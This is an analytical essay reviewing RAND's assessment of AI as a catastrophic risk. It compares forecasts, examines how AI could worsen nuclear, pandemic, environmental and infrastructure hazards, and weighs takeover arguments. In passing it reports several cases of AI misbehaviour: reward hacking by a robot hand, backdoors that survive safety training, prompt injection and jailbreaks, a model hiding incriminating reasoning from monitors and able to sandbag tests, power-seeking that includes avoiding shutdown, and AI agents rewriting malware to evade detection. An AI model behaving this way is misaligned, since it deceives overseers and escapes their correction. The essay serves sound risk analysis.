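A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The nuclear figures come from RAND's table, with one exception. RAND lists the superforecasters' estimate of nuclear catastrophe by 2050 as 0.83%, but Hadshar has 1.83%. RAND also gives Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01%, compared with 0.1% in Hadshar's summary. Both RAND figures look like copying errors.

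The two groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight. They also disagreed on whether AI or nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe. But each group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, which Congress would surely have wanted to know.

The paragraph leaves out high figures too, so the omission doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate the danger. Missing are the AI experts' 12% for 2100 and Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by about 2120, although the nuclear table includes Ord's figure for nuclear war. The most likely explanation is that different teams wrote the two chapters and nobody made them match. The omission makes expert opinion on AI look much more settled than it was.

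### The case for forecasts, and the reply

A risk described as "deeply uncertain" could be one in a thousand or one in three, and a government would respond to those very differently. In a structured forecast, people have to define the outcome and the date, give a probability and explain it, so others can see where they disagree.

Forecasts can also show what a judgement depends on. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The two groups therefore disagreed partly about whether powerful AI would arrive in time to do harm, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both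 assumed AGI by 2070.

Two other studies from the same institute come closer to what RAND wanted from its storylines. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and came up with 75 questions about events that would help settle the argument over AI risk. Each tree is a simple network of possible events with probabilities attached to the links, so it keeps the sequence of a storyline and adds numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities or if safeguards were in place. The experts thought that the abilities would raise the risk substantially.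 Comparing their estimates with and without those abilities gives the amplification as a ratio, for one of the hazards that RAND studied.

RAND's doubts about elicitation still have a lot of support, much of it from the tournament itself. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, barely moved either side. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since nobody would find out for decades who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

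The wording of a question can make an even bigger difference. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one format and about one in 15 million when the question asked for odds. Experts may be less suggestible, but by one reader's count, four of the seven earlier AI estimates in the participants' background material were exactly 5%. The experts also weren't a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

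The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the first results for both groups, covering the 38 questions with known answers so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

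This is some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve, and a weaker reason to trust them more on whether AI will kill people. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk, so nobody can yet use the scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

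RAND was therefore right not to adopt a single figure, but it could have shown Congress the range of estimates and who held which view, as it did for nuclear war. Results from the tournament support RAND's broader claim that people can plan without agreeing on the odds. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of both. When dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, however, the superforecasters at the end of the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second.

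### Newer surveys and forecasts

In autumn 2023, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues again found a median of about 5% for extremely bad outcomes (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*). The results came out in January 2024, nine months before the RAND report, which used the 2022 survey instead. The organisers ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as coming soon.

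Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. This closely matches the definition of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know and also do not agree.

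The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. But Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Panel results are also easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its *Introducing LEAP* after critics showed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question about what other panellists would think.

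In May and June 2026, the panel directly considered the risk of catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two possible futures. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow one, but matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

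| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. It also raises AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century, which the median expert put at about 30% if progress is slow and about two thirds if it is rapid. These figures depend on an assumption about progress, so they are not directly comparable with the tournament's, but they suggest that a good part of the uncertainty is about how capable AI will become. Agencies can track AI's capabilities from year to year, which is useful to planners even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

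The same survey shows that forecasters can also estimate the probability of harms other than mass death. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups nearly agree on this smaller question, though the superforecasters are more worried. Both groups most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the experts see about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. RAND could have listed that estimate under societal instability, where its own scale has no numbers.

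People who already worry about AI give much higher figures in surveys. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median predictions for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate, so they evidently know the technology, but they could still be wrong about extinction. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers note that people who choose this work usually already believe the danger is serious. A critic added that the guests came largely from one circle, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

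The survey's question also combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, which the Act treats separately. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

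## How does the report say AI could contribute to a catastrophe?

In the AI chapter, Kalra and Lathrop argue that AI would contribute to a catastrophe mainly by making some other danger worse. Malicious people might use it, or it might push an important system in a direction nobody wants. Kalra and Lathrop consider these possibilities for nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, and the failure of economies, governments and infrastructure. In each case, they think some step in the argument that AI could lead to catastrophe is weak. Evidence since 2024 has strengthened two of these arguments, those involving biology and computer security.

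### The amplification claim

Kalra and Lathrop write that AI "has no inherent kinetic or physical effect", so it has to act through something else. They compare it to pouring gas on a fire. Because AI works by influencing human decisions or taking them over, it can't set off a supervolcano, and the hazards they have in mind are mostly ones that people cause.

Kalra and Lathrop don't put numbers on their claim that AI amplifies catastrophic risks, but numbers make it easier to examine. If a catastrophe has a yearly probability r without AI, amplification means that AI raises this to m × r, where m is greater than 1, or makes the catastrophe worse if it happens. Martin Hellman's estimate for nuclear war is 1% a year, or about 54% by 2100. With that as r, saying that AI amplifies nuclear risk could mean that it makes war 10% more likely each year (m = 1.1), which would raise the chance by 2100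 to about 57%, or that it doubles the yearly risk, which would raise the chance to about 79%.

The multiplier can also be less than 1, where AI helps people to detect or reduce a danger.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment states without qualification in the overview table of its AI chapter that AI "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", but the chapter's later discussion is less certain. It says that AI could add "entropy and chaos" to existing problems and that current systems are capable enough to do it, but that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that this would lead to global catastrophic risks within the report's time frame. The report's view seems to be that AI makes bad things somewhat more likely, by an amount that nobody has shown to matter on a global scale.

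Kalra and Lathrop describe two ways AI could lead to a catastrophe, a division they take from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's philosophy paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A malicious actor could use AI to cause one, or AI could influence critical systems "in ways that are misaligned with human goals". The second category would include a trading program with a bug, since the AI doesn't need to have plans of its own.

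### The five contributing factors

Kalra and Lathrop break the two routes down into five factors, and admit that the divisions between them aren't tidy.

**Enabling information.** AI can give malicious people knowledge they lack. A program that designs medicines could design poisons if given a different goal. AI can also help people create disinformation. In Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign used it to make a fake video of the opposing candidate explaining how a market in human organs would work. Kalra and Lathrop say information helps bad actors only if they couldn't get it elsewhere and a lack of information was the main thing stopping them. Both conditions matter a great deal for biology.

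**Specification failure** happens when the score that developers train an AI system to maximise doesn't match their goal. In chess, the score and the goal are both winning. Most human goals are harder to write down, so developers use a stand-in. Social media companies, for example, have their algorithms maximise engagement. Divisive posts get more engagement, so users see more of them.

The chapter's best example is a robot hand that Paul Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 to grab a ball. A human watched through a camera and rewarded the hand each time it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. It did what the reward encouraged, without malfunctioning, and the human couldn't tell through the camera that it hadn't grabbed the ball.

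Kalra and Lathrop see the same trouble in attempts to train AI to be honest, since an evaluator can punish only detected lies. They add that early studies show such training may produce a better liar. The paper they cite, *Sleeper Agents*, has a narrower result. Its researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in language models and found that standard safety training failed to remove it. One kind of training taught the models to hide it better.

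**Robustness failure.** A system can also malfunction because its input is unlike its training data. Kalra and Lathrop cite *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs, and give error rates of up to 35.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. (The figure in the study's abstract is 34.7%, so this may be another copying error.) They blame training data in which more than 80% of the faces were light-skinned. The average error rate over all faces would have looked acceptable even though the program failed about a third of the time for one group. A warning system trained only on peacetime data could have a similar weakness, which its operators would discover only in a crisis.

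In an **adversarial attack**, someone makes an AI system fail on purpose. An attacker can corrupt the data from which the system learns, and Kalra and Lathrop cite work in which tampering with 0.1% of the data was enough. An attacker can also alter the system's input, as when researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car's vision program no longer recognised it. Newer attacks on chatbots include hidden instructions in web pages and prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model resists both much better than its predecessor did.

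**AI can make errors that are hard to detect or correct.** Kalra and Lathrop describe a lawyer who filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. Research on pilots, doctors and soldiers shows that trained people also stop checking a computer that is usually right, so Kalra and Lathrop don't attribute the lawyer's mistake to naivety. Errors can also be hard to fix, because engineers often can't tell why a large model went wrong, and retraining it costs money and may not work.

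Detection has become harder in one respect since the report came out. Recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Most of these findings come from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier model.

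None of RAND's five factors is about capability, a gap that makes the list much the same for a robot hand from 2017 as for a model from 2026 that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Kalra and Lathrop discuss rising capability in a short separate section, where they mention that more intelligent systems may be harder to control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes hazards in which a model fails at something people want from those in which it succeeds at something they don't want. Apart from enabling information, RAND's factors mostly concern failure.

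### Nuclear war

RAND's researchers rank the nuclear scenarios by likelihood, which they rarely do elsewhere in the chapter. They think the least likely scenario is that a badly designed AI system in nuclear command causes a detonation no human intended. They consider inadvertent escalation much more likely. In that scenario, a human orders a nuclear strike because of some mix of technical malfunction and misjudgement. Their example is a false report of an incoming strike, caused by a flaw in the system or by an attacker who had tampered with it.

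That chain depends on a leader believing the warning. A leader who has minutes to decide, and whose system has always been right before, may well believe it. The research on over-reliance suggests that training wouldn't reliably prevent this.

Kalra and Lathrop also describe a nuclear war started deliberately. Nuclear deterrence works because each side could still hit back after an attack. If one country thought its sensors and AI could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, it might risk an attack. They attribute this to "exaggerated faith in its technology", which implies that the technology probably wouldn't be good enough. But they also say that AI could improve a military's ability to locate a rival's nuclear forces. If that happened, that faith might be justified, and the rival would have a reason to fire early rather than lose its weapons.

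This scenario doesn't fit neatly into either of the two routes. The AI does what its owners want, and the owners may believe they are defending their country. The same is largely true of two other examples in the chapter, in which AI makes military deception easier and so contributes to an arms race and reduces trust. The danger in these cases comes from how two countries react to each other, and better-designed software wouldn't remove it.

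Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In November 2024, a few weeks after RAND published its report, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments are political statements, with no inspections or penalties.

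The Biden–Xi statement covers the scenario that RAND considers least likely. In the more likely scenario, a human already controls the decision but makes it on bad information. The 2022 wording is better because it covers informing the decision as well as making it. But a person can be present at every step and still contribute nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 guide for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the right test when it says that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that human "can actually exercise judgment".

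The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already partly automated. AI could change how those systems process and verify a possible launch and how they present it to officials. This might make a false alarm less likely, if the AI caught mistakes that a tired officer would miss. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems but work on the safety frameworks for managing it has not begun. It wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for failures.

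The underlying nuclear risk has probably grown as well, so any amplification by AI now starts from a higher level. In its nuclear chapter, RAND expected more danger in a world with less arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is a little more hopeful about AI. It suggests that countries might find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

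### Pandemics

To cause a pandemic deliberately, someone must want to do so, learn how to make or obtain a suitable pathogen, do the laboratory work, and release the pathogen. Kalra and Lathrop think AI helps mainly with the learning. They think it helps less with the laboratory work, writing that "the path from knowledge to practice is long and difficult" and that an attacker would still need physical tools.

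The chapter warns of "new molecules with pandemic potential", but its main example is an odd choice. In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set a program for finding medicines to favour toxicity, and it produced a long list of possible chemical weapons. A poison doesn't spread from one person to another, so it can't cause a pandemic. The warning conflates chemical weapons with pandemics, which call for different skills and different defences.

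The chapter's other study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for RAND (2024), is closer to the subject. Researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Some teams, chosen at random, had a language model as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Experts then scored the plans. RAND published the final results months before the assessment and reported that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Kalra and Lathrop mention only that a model had suggested a way to spread toxins and a cover story for getting hold of a dangerous agent. They leave out the main result, even though it supports their view that information isn't enough.

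The test was narrow and used models from the summer of 2023. OpenAI ran a similar one and found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies measured access to information, not the ability to make anything, so even these small effects might be overstated. Hooker of Cohere Labs and others later reviewed the research, found much of it speculative or weak in its methods, and saw no immediate risk from the AI of the time.

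RAND has since published a paper disputing the idea that laboratory work is the hard part of making a biological weapon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb. They think most of what such a project requires can be put into words, and that a language model can provide it. They tested three models from 2024 in conversation and judged their guidance on producing a live virus to be accurate. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

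Accurate instructions don't guarantee that a beginner will succeed, though, and we can't infer from one determined bomb-maker how many others tried and failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus. One group had language models and the other had only the internet. In the internet group, 6.6% completed the work, and the AI group did no better. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

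Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. The estimate is roughly the multiplier that the RAND chapter lacked, at least for one step of the chain.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two groups were compared. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting as much from them as they could have. Together, these two studies give good support to Kalra and Lathrop's distinction between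 knowing and doing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the same distinction and describes skill as often the main barrier.

But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have become more worried since then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts the danger into two levels. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at the lower level but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System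 Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, reached the same conclusion, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this ability.

AI is also starting to do more than give advice. In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological design software. The agents could handle the first steps of using it, which might open such software to people who lack the training. Lee and colleagues leave it to further tests to establish whether the agents can design anything dangerous with it.

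The obstacle that Kalra and Lathrop rely on may also stop a beginner at the bench, but it won't stop a professional with a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of Claude users doing biological research that could help with weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were scientists. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that they had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, though Anthropic was unsure what they were trying to do. One of them had wanted help with a grant application. Scientists like these already have access to equipment, so a model that saves them time or fills a gap in their expertise removes one of the few obstacles they have.

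The chain is stronger than it was in 2024, especially for people who already have skills and equipment. For an untrained person, the best experiment so far still supports RAND's assessment.

### Environmental damage

Kalra and Lathrop start from harms that people already cause. A farmer who clears a forest gets the crop, while everybody shares the loss, so nobody counts the forest's value when deciding whether to clear it. They describe this as a human version of misalignment. An AI system that maximised farm output would cause the same harm faster if its developers had left forests out of its goal, and a system that looked for places to mine could damage rivers in the same way.

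RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment does not consider such activities likely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It cites Nick Bostrom for the extreme case, in which AI uses up the resources that human life depends on, and presents this as a hypothesis. The chain of events also requires people to keep following the AI's recommendations while the damage is visible and growing. People sometimes do this, as the history of fossil fuels shows, but they would have many years to stop.

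AI's own energy use is a separate concern. The chapter quotes an estimate that training one model released about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, compared with 11,000 pounds a year for an average person. Emissions equal to those of about 55 people for a year are a reason to care about efficiency, but they are nowhere near a global catastrophe. Kalra and Lathrop also mention a comparison with the energy use of small countries, which is more serious because it concerns the whole industry.

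The conclusion about environmental catastrophe in Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment is hard to follow. The report says that AI causing a global environmental catastrophe is "about as likely as humans causing global environmental catastrophe", and that this already seems high. If this means that AI leaves the likelihood unchanged, then AI does not amplify the risk. If it means that AI adds a second danger as large as the first, the claim is alarming, but nothing in the section supports it, and it would contradict the report's statement that the evidence for global catastrophe is inadequate. The environmental chain is the weakest of the four in the chapter.

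### Markets, politics and infrastructure

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of an undetected glitch in new high-speed software. Kalra and Lathrop use this example to show how fast an automated system can do harm. They imagine financial AI making mistakes too large for people to reverse in time.

The Knight example shows how quickly a program can cause losses, but not how those losses could become a catastrophe. Knight's program was ordinary software, and its loss, though ruinous for the firm, would have to be more than 20,000 times as large to reach the $10 trillion threshold in the United Nations paper that RAND discusses. For losses to grow that large, many institutions would have to fail together, perhaps because they all used similar models and sold the same assets at the same moment. The chapter doesn't explain how that would happen.

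Kalra and Lathrop note that people have already used AI to manipulate opinion and voting, and they worry that more such manipulation could divide populations, provoke civil conflict and help fascist movements. They also point out that power grids and water plants depend on industrial control systems that hackers already attack. Operators have begun to use AI to detect intruders, but an attacker could corrupt its training data so that it misses them. Someone could also overload the grid by tricking consumers into using electricity at the wrong time.

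They then write that, for all of these systems, whether a disruption becomes a global catastrophe will be determined by how weak and how closely connected the systems are, "rather than by revolutionary capabilities brought on by AI". This judgement, or at least the part about AI capabilities, has held up worse against later events than any of their other views on the four chains.

In the infrastructure pages, AI is nearly always the target, which attackers poison or fool. By 2026 it had become attackers' main tool. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The company strengthened its safeguards before the release. Anthropic's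 *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) similarly warns that its models' abilities could cause serious damage if people misused them without safeguards.

Attackers have already used these abilities. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including banks and chemical manufacturers. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described how the method had spread to criminals and lone activists. One group, whose methods fit Russian state espionage, had AI agents watch for antivirus programs that recognised its malware and rewrite the malware until it went undetected. The company concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Only one of these operations used its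 strongest models, and that one did not involve hacking.

The same cases support the first half of RAND's judgement. One criminal, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a single software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The damage spread because the companies were closely connected, as Kalra and Lathrop would have predicted. But AI determined how many people could exploit those connections, and how quickly. A system becomes more vulnerable as more people become able to find its weak spots.

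Nearly all of this was theft or spying. At an energy company, some of the intruders claimed that they could control the electric car chargers in customers' homes, which is far less serious than a national blackout. The same tools help defenders, and Anthropic gave some of them early access to its strongest model so that they could repair important software first. But defenders have to install each repair everywhere, because attackers need only one flaw, and water plants and power stations are often slow to update their equipment. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks seem the most likely causes of AI's first large disasters, as some forecasters expected.

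### Does AI only amplify?

The evidence on biology and hacking fits well with the idea that AI amplifies existing threats. The weapons and motives are old, but AI makes the weapons available to more people or saves time for those who already have them. Chin finds no credible claim that AI has suggested a new route to a biological weapon. In the cyberattacks, humans still chose the targets.

As a general account of AI risk, though, the claim that AI amplifies existing hazards is partly true by definition. People in any catastrophe die of disease, injury, hunger or cold, so their deaths could always be classified under an older hazard. If an AI system released a virus in pursuit of its own goal, RAND's scheme would treat the event as a pandemic amplified by AI, even though no human had wanted one. Whether a human intended the release wouldn't affect how hospitals treated patients, but it matters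 for prevention, because looking for people with bad intentions would not uncover this kind of threat.

AI's lack of a "physical effect" also distinguishes it from the other hazards less than it seems to. Nuclear war kills by blast and fire, but it starts with an order, which has no physical effect either. If a decision can be the source of nuclear war, it is hard to see why AI, which increasingly makes decisions, should count only as something that intensifies other hazards.

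Kalra and Lathrop discuss each domain separately, in a few paragraphs, and also leave out how the hazards could combine. The same AI models can affect all of them together, and the effects can make each other worse. The Federation of American Scientists notes that even limited cyberattacks can raise the risk of misperception and escalation. If a cyberattack caused a blackout during a standoff between nuclear powers, it might look like the start of a war.

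The total risk, roughly, is the sum of the existing risks, each with its own multiplier, plus whatever risk would not exist without AI:

R = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + n

If AI only multiplies existing risks, it can't create a risk of AI systems taking over from people, because that risk is zero in a world without AI and any multiple of zero is zero. Kalra and Lathrop nevertheless include the "disempowerment of human decisionmaking" among the existing risks that AI amplifies. This is defensible for gradual disempowerment, since people have long been losing control of their lives to bureaucracies, markets and dictators, and AI could speed that up, but not for a sudden takeover by machines, which has no earlier version to amplify.

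Other writers treat loss of control as a separate risk. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two catastrophic risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Much like RAND, the Federation of American Scientists says AI makes existing risks worse, but it adds that AI systems "may also present new risks", including systems that people can't control.

Kalra and Lathrop also stop short of claiming that AI only amplifies other risks. They write that people can understand AI's risks "primarily" as amplification, they discuss takeover under its own heading, and the report's summary chart has a separate entry for unaligned AGI. They treat n as small because they found no compelling evidence for a takeover. That claim has to be judged on the evidence, and the image of gas on a fire doesn't support it.

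## Why did the report find no compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years, and does that hold up?

Kalra and Lathrop thought the case for an AI takeover consisted of arguments with no evidence behind them. That is a roughly fair description of the research published by 2024, though it understates what researchers already knew about some of the steps. It doesn't hold up as reassurance about the next 30 years, because the two sources they cite in support are about other subjects, and their reason for not judging the next century also applies to the next 30 years.

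### The two paragraphs on takeover

The AI chapter covers takeover in two paragraphs under the heading "Global Human Disempowerment". Disempowerment means people lose effective control over their collective future to AI systems, suddenly or gradually. Kalra and Lathrop start by citing *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, and note that the idea has since moved from science fiction into the media, government and universities.

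They then summarise the worry. AI might become "superintelligent or supercapable", either by design or by improving itself. Humans might then be unable to notice, understand or resist what it did. It could have any goals, and might pursue them by taking power and resources from people. They quote the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who joked in 1970 that computers might "decide to keep us as pets" if they got control.

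That is a fair short version, but it leaves out why a machine with a harmless goal would seek power, which newcomers usually find hardest to believe. The usual answer is that money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a system could seek them even if its goal has nothing to do with ruling.

Kalra and Lathrop call the likelihood of an AI takeover over the next century "unknowable", because nobody can predict how technology will develop or how people will use it. Over 30 years, they see "no compelling evidence" that a takeover could occur. They add that even if people lost control of a supercapable AI, it would be unclear how a catastrophe would follow, and that such scenarios "remain thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

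Kalra and Lathrop found no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could happen by about 2054. The word "could" makes this finding stronger than it looks, because it concerns whether a takeover is possible, not just whether it is likely. They made a weaker claim about AI's effects on other hazards, finding inadequate evidence that those effects would lead to global catastrophic risks.

They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

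1. A takeover would require AI far more capable than people.
2. No compelling evidence shows that AI could reach that level and escape human control within 30 years.
3. Even if it did, nobody has shown how its actions would cause a global catastrophe.
4. A scenario that rests on reasoning alone is a thought exercise, and an assessment of evidence shouldn't treat it as a demonstrated risk.

### Does a takeover need superintelligence?

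People could also lose control by handing it to AI systems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen once AI systems work faster and more cheaply than people. A company that pays staff to check every AI decision has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Armed forces and governments face similar pressure. As they all cut back on checking, AI systems could gradually take over important roles in society without having to "plot for influence".

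All of this requires only AI that is good and cheap enough, not a machine that can outwit everybody, and competitors who don't trust each other to hold back.

RAND's own staff had raised the possibility of a slow AI catastrophe. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a newsletter from March 2024, summarises a discussion among five of its experts. Benjamin Boudreaux worried about harms that build up over time and erode the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives. He compared AI to climate change and thought it "might be a slow-moving catastrophe". The newsletter reports that Kalra, another of the five, was less worried about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and rising inequality. Her main concern about AI was a world in which people can't tell fact from fiction.

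Kalra and Lathrop list the disempowerment of human decision-making among AI's slower-moving risks. But they consider only superintelligence when they assess disempowerment, so their 30-year finding doesn't cover gradual disempowerment.

Boudreaux's view is an expert's worry rather than a measurement, and a gradual loss of control leaves more time to notice and reverse it. Still, the chapter doesn't state whether RAND considers a gradual loss of control plausible by the 2050s.

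### What the footnote supports

One footnote, citing two works, supports the 30-year finding. The first work is a *Nature* news article, whose opening appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI consciousness*. It reports comments to the United Nations by three consciousness scientists, who said that nobody knows whether AI systems could become conscious and wanted more funding to study the question. They raised, for example, the question of whether people should be allowed to switch off a conscious AI after use. The scientists' organisation, AMCS, says its main recommendation is to speed up consciousness research as part of the global governance of AI.

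Consciousness has little to do with takeover. A chess program beats people without feeling anything, and Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator wouldn't need feelings either. Perhaps Kalra and Lathrop were thinking of films in which a computer becomes conscious and rebels. Even then, the scientists' message was that nobody knows, which doesn't support a judgement about 30 years.

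In the second, more relevant work, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent from smaller language models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. They argue that the abruptness often comes from how researchers measure performance.

Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer, and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

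| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model's skill with single digits improves steadily, but its score on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A measure that gives partial credit would show steady progress.

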